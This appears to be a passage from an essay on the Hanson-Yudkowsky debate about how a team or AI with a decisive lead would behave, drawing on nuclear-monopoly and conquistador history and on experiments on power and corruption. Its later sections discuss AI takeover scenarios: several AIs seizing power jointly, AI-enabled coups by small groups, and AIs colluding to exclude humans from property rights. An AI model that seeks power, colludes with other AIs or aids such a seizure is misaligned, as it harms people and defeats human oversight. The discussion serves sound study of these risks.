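The builders would also have to decide some things that CEV could not settle, such as how much agreement to require. One reader pointed out that requiring near-unanimity would let a small minority who thought death was good for people stop everyone else from becoming immortal, while requiring much less would let 99% of people agree to kill the other 1%. Another reader asked whether human ideas of goodness would still make sense when something almost infinitely powerful applied them.

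People still argue about who should choose. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, which Gans (2026) collected, the economist Daron Acemoglu accepts that current models do things that conflict with human objectives, but asks "Which humans? Whose objectives?" Making AIs obey their developers would not settle whose objectives they should serve.

Hanson has come to worry less than Yudkowsky about whether future minds will share present human values. In a 2023 essay that Panickssery posted on the EA Forum as *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he attributed fear of AI partly to prejudice and a general fear of change. His own list of interviews, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, includes one from that August titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". Yudkowsky and Soares deny that prejudice drives their view. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write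 that they too could love strange and alien minds, and that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin that hope as well. Hanson has more recently worried about civilisation as a whole. In an interview with The Trajectory, a podcast about what should succeed humanity, he warned that humanity is losing its ability to adapt, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order.

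### What would you do with unlimited power?

In *Not Taking Over the World*, published on 15 December 2008, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if someone gave him unlimited power that he could use with perfect precision, "so as to not take over the world". Yudkowsky argued that doing nothing is also a choice, because it leaves sick people sick and poor people poor. He would respect that choice in someone who feared destroying the world by acting, but he did not think it was the best use of the power.

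He also argued that unlimited power removes most excuses for treating people badly. Someone who has it does not need to crush enemies or watch people in case they rebel, so anyone who did so anyway would just be a tyrant who enjoyed power. A real team would not be so secure. If it were a few months ahead of its rivals and afraid of losing its lead, it could sincerely claim that it had to spy on them or stop them. A well-meaning team might therefore behave worse with a narrow lead than with an unshakeable one.

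Hanson answered by imagining a dozen people standing around a pedestal that holds the one ring of power, which makes whoever takes it invincible. He would take the ring if he believed that no deal was possible, that someone else was about to grab it, and that he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully, decide whom to ask for advice, and listen to them.

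His rule is reasonable for one person but dangerous for a group. Most of the dozen may think they would use the ring better than whoever is likely to grab it, and each knows the others may be thinking the same. Although they all mean well, they may then all rush for it, as in Hanson's self-fulfilling war, even if every one of them would have preferred a deal.

Yudkowsky pointed out that he had asked what Hanson would do with the ring, given that he already had it. He then asked what Hanson would advise if the economist Tyler Cowen had it instead. Hanson said he would recommend "no sudden moves". He said he could not know what he would conclude after careful thought without doing the thinking, which seemed like a lot of effort now for such an unlikely problem. He approved of Yudkowsky working on it, but feared that if too many people overestimated its likelihood, more important scenarios would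 get too little attention.

Hanson had explained his suspicion of dramatic stories earlier that month in "Types of Distrust", now called *Distrusting Drama*. People may make dramatic claims because they gain from them, because they are mentally unwell, because they have analysed the evidence sloppily, or because they have grown too attached to their own vague new concepts. He suspected Yudkowsky of the last. Such suspicion is a fair reason to ask for better evidence that anyone will ever gain a decisive lead, but it does not help predict what they would do with it.

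Hanson was still recommending delay in 2019. He told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could spend the resources on something else in the meantime. That advice depends on getting enough warning. A team that started thinking about how to use its power only after it had a decisive lead would have to do so while its rivals were catching up or preparing to attack.

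Hanson later compared an AI takeover to a coup. He argued that coups already happen among humans, so people need a special reason to worry about AI coups in particular, such as Yudkowsky's belief that progress will come in large jumps. A commenter on *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, a LessWrong page about Hanson's post, replied that many people who expect smoother progress, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano, still worry about AI coups. Their worry doesn't require one team or machine to get far ahead, because several AIs could advance together and seize power jointly, as Yudkowsky warned in 2008.

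## How people with a sudden lead have behaved, and what that says about AI

Hanson never named the small teams he had in mind, and neither of the two cases below is his. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to take control of the world. Two small Spanish expeditions brought down the largest states in the Americas. Because these cases were picked for contrast, they cannot show how often winners behave well, but they can help show what, if anything, held the winners back.

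### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons began in the summer of 1945, when American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

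The Soviet Union wanted to ban bombs and destroy the existing ones first, with controls afterwards, and it refused to give up its veto. Each side preferred the order that suited it. The Americans were offering to give up their lead, but on terms that protected them until the last step. Under Baruch's plan, they would have kept their bombs while inspectors went into Soviet territory, and would still have known how to build more afterwards.

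Some people wanted to use the lead while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control of atomic weapons. President Truman's government never adopted that policy. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States flew in food and coal. It also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none modified to carry atomic bombs.

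Conscience may have played some part in this restraint. Truman told his cabinet in August 1945 that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, although he had already used two bombs. But the lead was less decisive than it looks. The Americans had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and few aircraft that could carry them, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. A preventive war would also have needed support from Congress, allies and a public that had only just got its soldiers home.

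All of these reasons favoured restraint, so it is hard to say how much of that restraint came from good character. A government with thousands of bombs, no exposed allies and no voters might have acted differently. The objection that the United States was not a small team matters a good deal, because a country that size has many people who can refuse to cooperate.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests come closer to Hanson's small teams. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, used them to argue that a group can take over without first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined.

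Kokotajlo writes that by the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannons, 13 boats, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. At most about one in 80 of his soldiers was Spanish. His main allies came from Tlaxcala, a city whose people had already been thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war there was ending. He captured the emperor Atahualpa, collected an enormous ransom in gold and silver, and then had him executed.

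The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their native allies and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala did better than most and kept some privileges under Spanish rule, but it had helped to install rulers it could not remove. Its leaders had fought beside Cortés and had plenty of chances to use what Hanson calls the usual human ways of judging friendliness, but they had seen only how he treated people he still needed. In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson (2008) attributes a similar worry about AI to Yudkowsky, who thought that an AI's values when weak would be poor evidence of its values when strong.

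Little restrained the conquerors. The governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés in 1520, but Cortés defeated him and recruited his men. In 1542 the Spanish crown passed laws to limit the colonists' hold over native labour. Colonists in Peru, led by Pizarro's brother Gonzalo, rebelled and killed the viceroy sent to enforce the laws. The crown was an ocean away, so it could punish such people only eventually. It executed Gonzalo in 1548.

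It is less clear that better tools gave the Spaniards a decisive lead. Some of Kokotajlo's readers replied that disease was a large part of the reason the Spaniards won, since smallpox killed much of the Aztec population and disrupted the army's command. Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, had no such epidemic to help him, but he captured trading ports rather than empires. I think the conquests are better evidence that a small group can turn a modest advantage into a decisive one by exploiting other people's quarrels. UberTool's route to power instead depended on secrecy and self-sufficiency.

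These cases also became famous because the Spaniards won. Narváez led another expedition, to Florida, in 1528, and only four of the roughly 300 men who marched inland survived. A fair estimate of a small force's chances would have to count expeditions like his. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases did not prove anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading some history books had not changed his overall opinion.

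### Does power corrupt?

The conquistadors had crossed an ocean to get rich, so their conduct is weak evidence of what power does to people who start with good intentions. Yudkowsky had written about such people in October 2008, a month before "Friendly Teams". He suggested that evolution may have favoured rebels who sincerely believe they would rule better than the present rulers, because sincere people are more convincing than liars. Once in power, these rebels find that they enjoy it and, without having planned to, start to serve themselves as their successful ancestors did.

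In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky concluded that people run on "corrupted hardware", so when seizing power for everyone's sake seems right to someone, that is poor evidence that it is right. People should therefore follow a rule against cheating to seize power, even when breaking it seems likely to help the whole group.

The rule is awkward for anyone who wants to build the first superintelligence because they expect to use it better than their rivals would. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would take the choice of values away from the builders, which removes some of the temptation. But they would still have to decide whether their design was sound and when to switch it on.

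His evolutionary story is hard to test, but it implies that decent people will behave worse when they get power, which experimenters can check. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) did so with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They randomly picked 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money with followers in the same room.

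By default the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up 10 points to give each follower 20 more, or gain 50 points while the followers lost 60 in total. The experimenters varied leaders' power by giving them either one follower or three, and either three options or four. With the fourth option, the leader gained 150 points and the followers lost 180. In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same set-up with 149 leaders at another European university.

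| Leader's position | Selfish choices, Bendahan and colleagues (model estimate) | Selfish choices, Giurge and colleagues (share of leaders) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In the first experiment, each kind of power made leaders more selfish. The second experiment replicated only half of that result. The extra option again made leaders take more, but extra followers made no clear difference to what leaders chose. Extra followers did lower leaders' scores on a test of principled moral reasoning.

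Bendahan and colleagues also ran a longer experiment with 168 leaders. Before anyone knew who would lead, they asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. Low-power leaders had one follower and three options throughout, while high-power leaders got two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those with low power never made a selfish choice in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

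These results are striking, but they may not show that power changed anyone's character. The experimenters modelled a leader's satisfaction as

U = L + *l*x − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

where L is the money the leader starts with, x is how far the leader goes in taking from the followers, *l* is the gain from each step, and n is the most that social norms allow. The last term is the guilt of going beyond the norm, and c(p), the guilt per step, falls as power p rises. In this model a leader breaks the norm only if *l* is greater than c(p). A bigger prize with proportionally bigger harm should make no difference, so if the fourth option makes more leaders selfish, power must have dulled their guilt.

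But a leader may feel equally bad about any selfish choice, large or small. If it takes 100 points to make up for that guilt, the leader will refuse 50 points and accept 150 without having changed. The fourth option may just have offered enough money to tempt more people. Extra followers also spread the harm more thinly, as the experimenters acknowledge. A selfish choice that cost a single follower 60 points cost each of three followers only 20.

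Which explanation is right may not matter much for predicting how winners would behave. A decisive lead would be a far bigger prize than 150 points, and if ordinary people give in to temptation when the prize is big enough, outsiders have reason to worry even if power doesn't change anyone's character. The greater difficulty is that students dividing a few dollars are in a very different position from a team deciding what to do with the world. The students were anonymous, faced no punishment and had no reputation to protect. They also hadn't sought power, and the people who win a race for it may be better or worse than average.

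Other research suggests that the effect of power varies a good deal. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others. The effect seemed to depend on whether anyone was watching, since people who felt powerful helped more when others could see them, by about 0.75 standard deviations, and perhaps less when nobody could. The second estimate is unreliable because it rests on only 13 results, several of which are reported inconsistently, as negative numbers with confidence intervals entirely above zero.

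*Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies, which found that power affects behaviour mainly through people's feelings and amplifies the traits they already have. If so, it matters a great deal which team gains a decisive lead, because its members' existing traits would shape how they treat the world.

Choosing leaders by their testosterone levels would be a mistake, however. Bendahan and colleagues found the most corruption among leaders with both high power and high testosterone. But in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men either testosterone or a placebo, and the two groups' average gifts out of $10 differed by less than four cents. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*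 reports no link between giving and longer-term testosterone levels. Neither study varied power, so testosterone could still matter in combination with high power.

### Would an AI be corrupted, or help someone who was?

Yudkowsky did not expect power to corrupt a Friendly AI. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* he wrote that corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation, and that it would not appear by itself in an AI's code any more than the AI's transistors would start to bleed. He therefore did not think such an AI would need the human rule against letting ends justify means.

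That argument fits an AI that people write from scratch. Today's leading models instead learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about ambition and revenge, and could pick up human habits without evolving them. An AI also doesn't need to enjoy power to seek it, since power helps with almost any goal. If it were free of the human weakness but had bad goals, it might keep to its plan better than a person would.

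The more immediate danger may be an AI that does as its owners ask. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group act without human helpers. This would remove the restraint common to both historical cases. Truman could not have fought a preventive war without aircrews and generals, and Cortés could not have taken the Aztec capital without the Tlaxcalans.

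As a rough illustration, suppose that each person in a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret. If obedient machines replaced 990 of those people, the chance would rise to about 90%.

AI could also make coups harder. If a company trained its models to refuse to help with one, every copy might refuse, whereas a plotter who relies on human helpers can keep looking until someone agrees. But this works only if the plotters cannot retrain the models, and the people who run the company are best placed to do that. Outsiders would need a way to check what the models were trained to refuse and whose orders they followed.

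Davidson also asked in 2025 whether a takeover by people might be worse than a takeover by AI. There is a reasonable case that it might be, since companies try to train their models to be honest and considerate, while a person who seizes the world has probably been unusually ruthless.

The best reply is that an AI that has taken over is not a typical AI. Unless people wanted it to take over, its training failed in at least one very important way, so we can infer little about it from how well ordinary models behave. Even a brutal dictator usually wants some people to live and be happy, but an AI might have no use for people at all. An AI with no interest in people would also lack the wish some dictators have had to humiliate or torture them. An AI takeover may therefore carry more risk of extinction than a human one, but less risk of lasting cruelty.

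### Would AIs keep the institutions that protect people?

Hanson thought that people might be safe even among powerful and selfish minds. In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December 2008, he argued that large-scale cooperation does not depend on affection. People cooperate with strangers because they dislike risk, because fighting destroys what they are fighting over, and because institutions such as property rights enforce deals that benefit both sides. He argued that emulations would not exterminate humans, mainly because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept the peace among emulations.

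Yudkowsky replied that human economies depend both on self-interest and on an evolved sense of honour that makes people keep agreements even when nobody is checking. Without it, he thought, the economy would fall apart or need to spend vastly more on policing. He pointed to failed states where police stop buses to collect bribes, and asked readers to imagine the same police with no restraint at all.

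He also thought Hanson had picked the easier claim to defend, that no AI will get far ahead of the other AIs, rather than that AIs as a group will not get far ahead of people. AIs that did not value people, he argued, could easily agree to write "the statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans out of the system".

Hanson answered that most economists would disagree. Selfish creatures would have to spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more, and AIs would find it "far from easy" to exterminate humans while preserving the institutions they relied on. He also asked why AIs not designed to be friendly should be completely selfish.

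Suppose people own 1% of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize people's share, they might stop trusting each other's property rights and lose half of their own wealth in the resulting conflict. The seizure pays only if the chance of this is below about 2%. Hanson thought that breaking the rules would be dangerous for the AIs, but Yudkowsky thought the danger would be close to zero, because an AI could watch all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers. Hanson had himself suggested that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove that they would keep a promise. That ability would help AIs trust each other under the existing laws, but it would also help them agree on new laws that left people out.

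The Spanish conquests give Yudkowsky some support here. The Spaniards paid the crown its share of the treasure and took their disputes with each other to court, but they broke their treaties with native allies. They could distinguish those treaties from their obligations to other Spaniards, and breaking the treaties did not make the other obligations worthless. Hanson could fairly reply that people and AIs would start out under the same laws, which would make it harder to exclude one group. Pizarro's men also fought a civil war over the spoils, so even the protections they gave each other did not always hold.

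Hanson did not expect AIs to honour every old claim. On 9 December he wrote that a system giving most future income to a few "ancients", people left over from an earlier age, would collapse because nobody would enforce it. He thought more limited rights, such as those to land or sunlight, would probably survive, and that the economy would be so rich that even a tiny fraction of its income would be plenty to live on.

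Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain exactly how a poor majority of AIs would reject the old legal system. Hanson's position is weak here, because AIs that could agree to cut people's share of the economy from most of it to a sliver might also be able to agree to cut it to nothing. His best answer is that a sliver is hardly worth the risk of taking. That protects people only while the AIs still see a risk, and Hanson did not say what would maintain that risk as they became better at making agreements with each other. He said he would consider writing another post about rebellion against such legacies.
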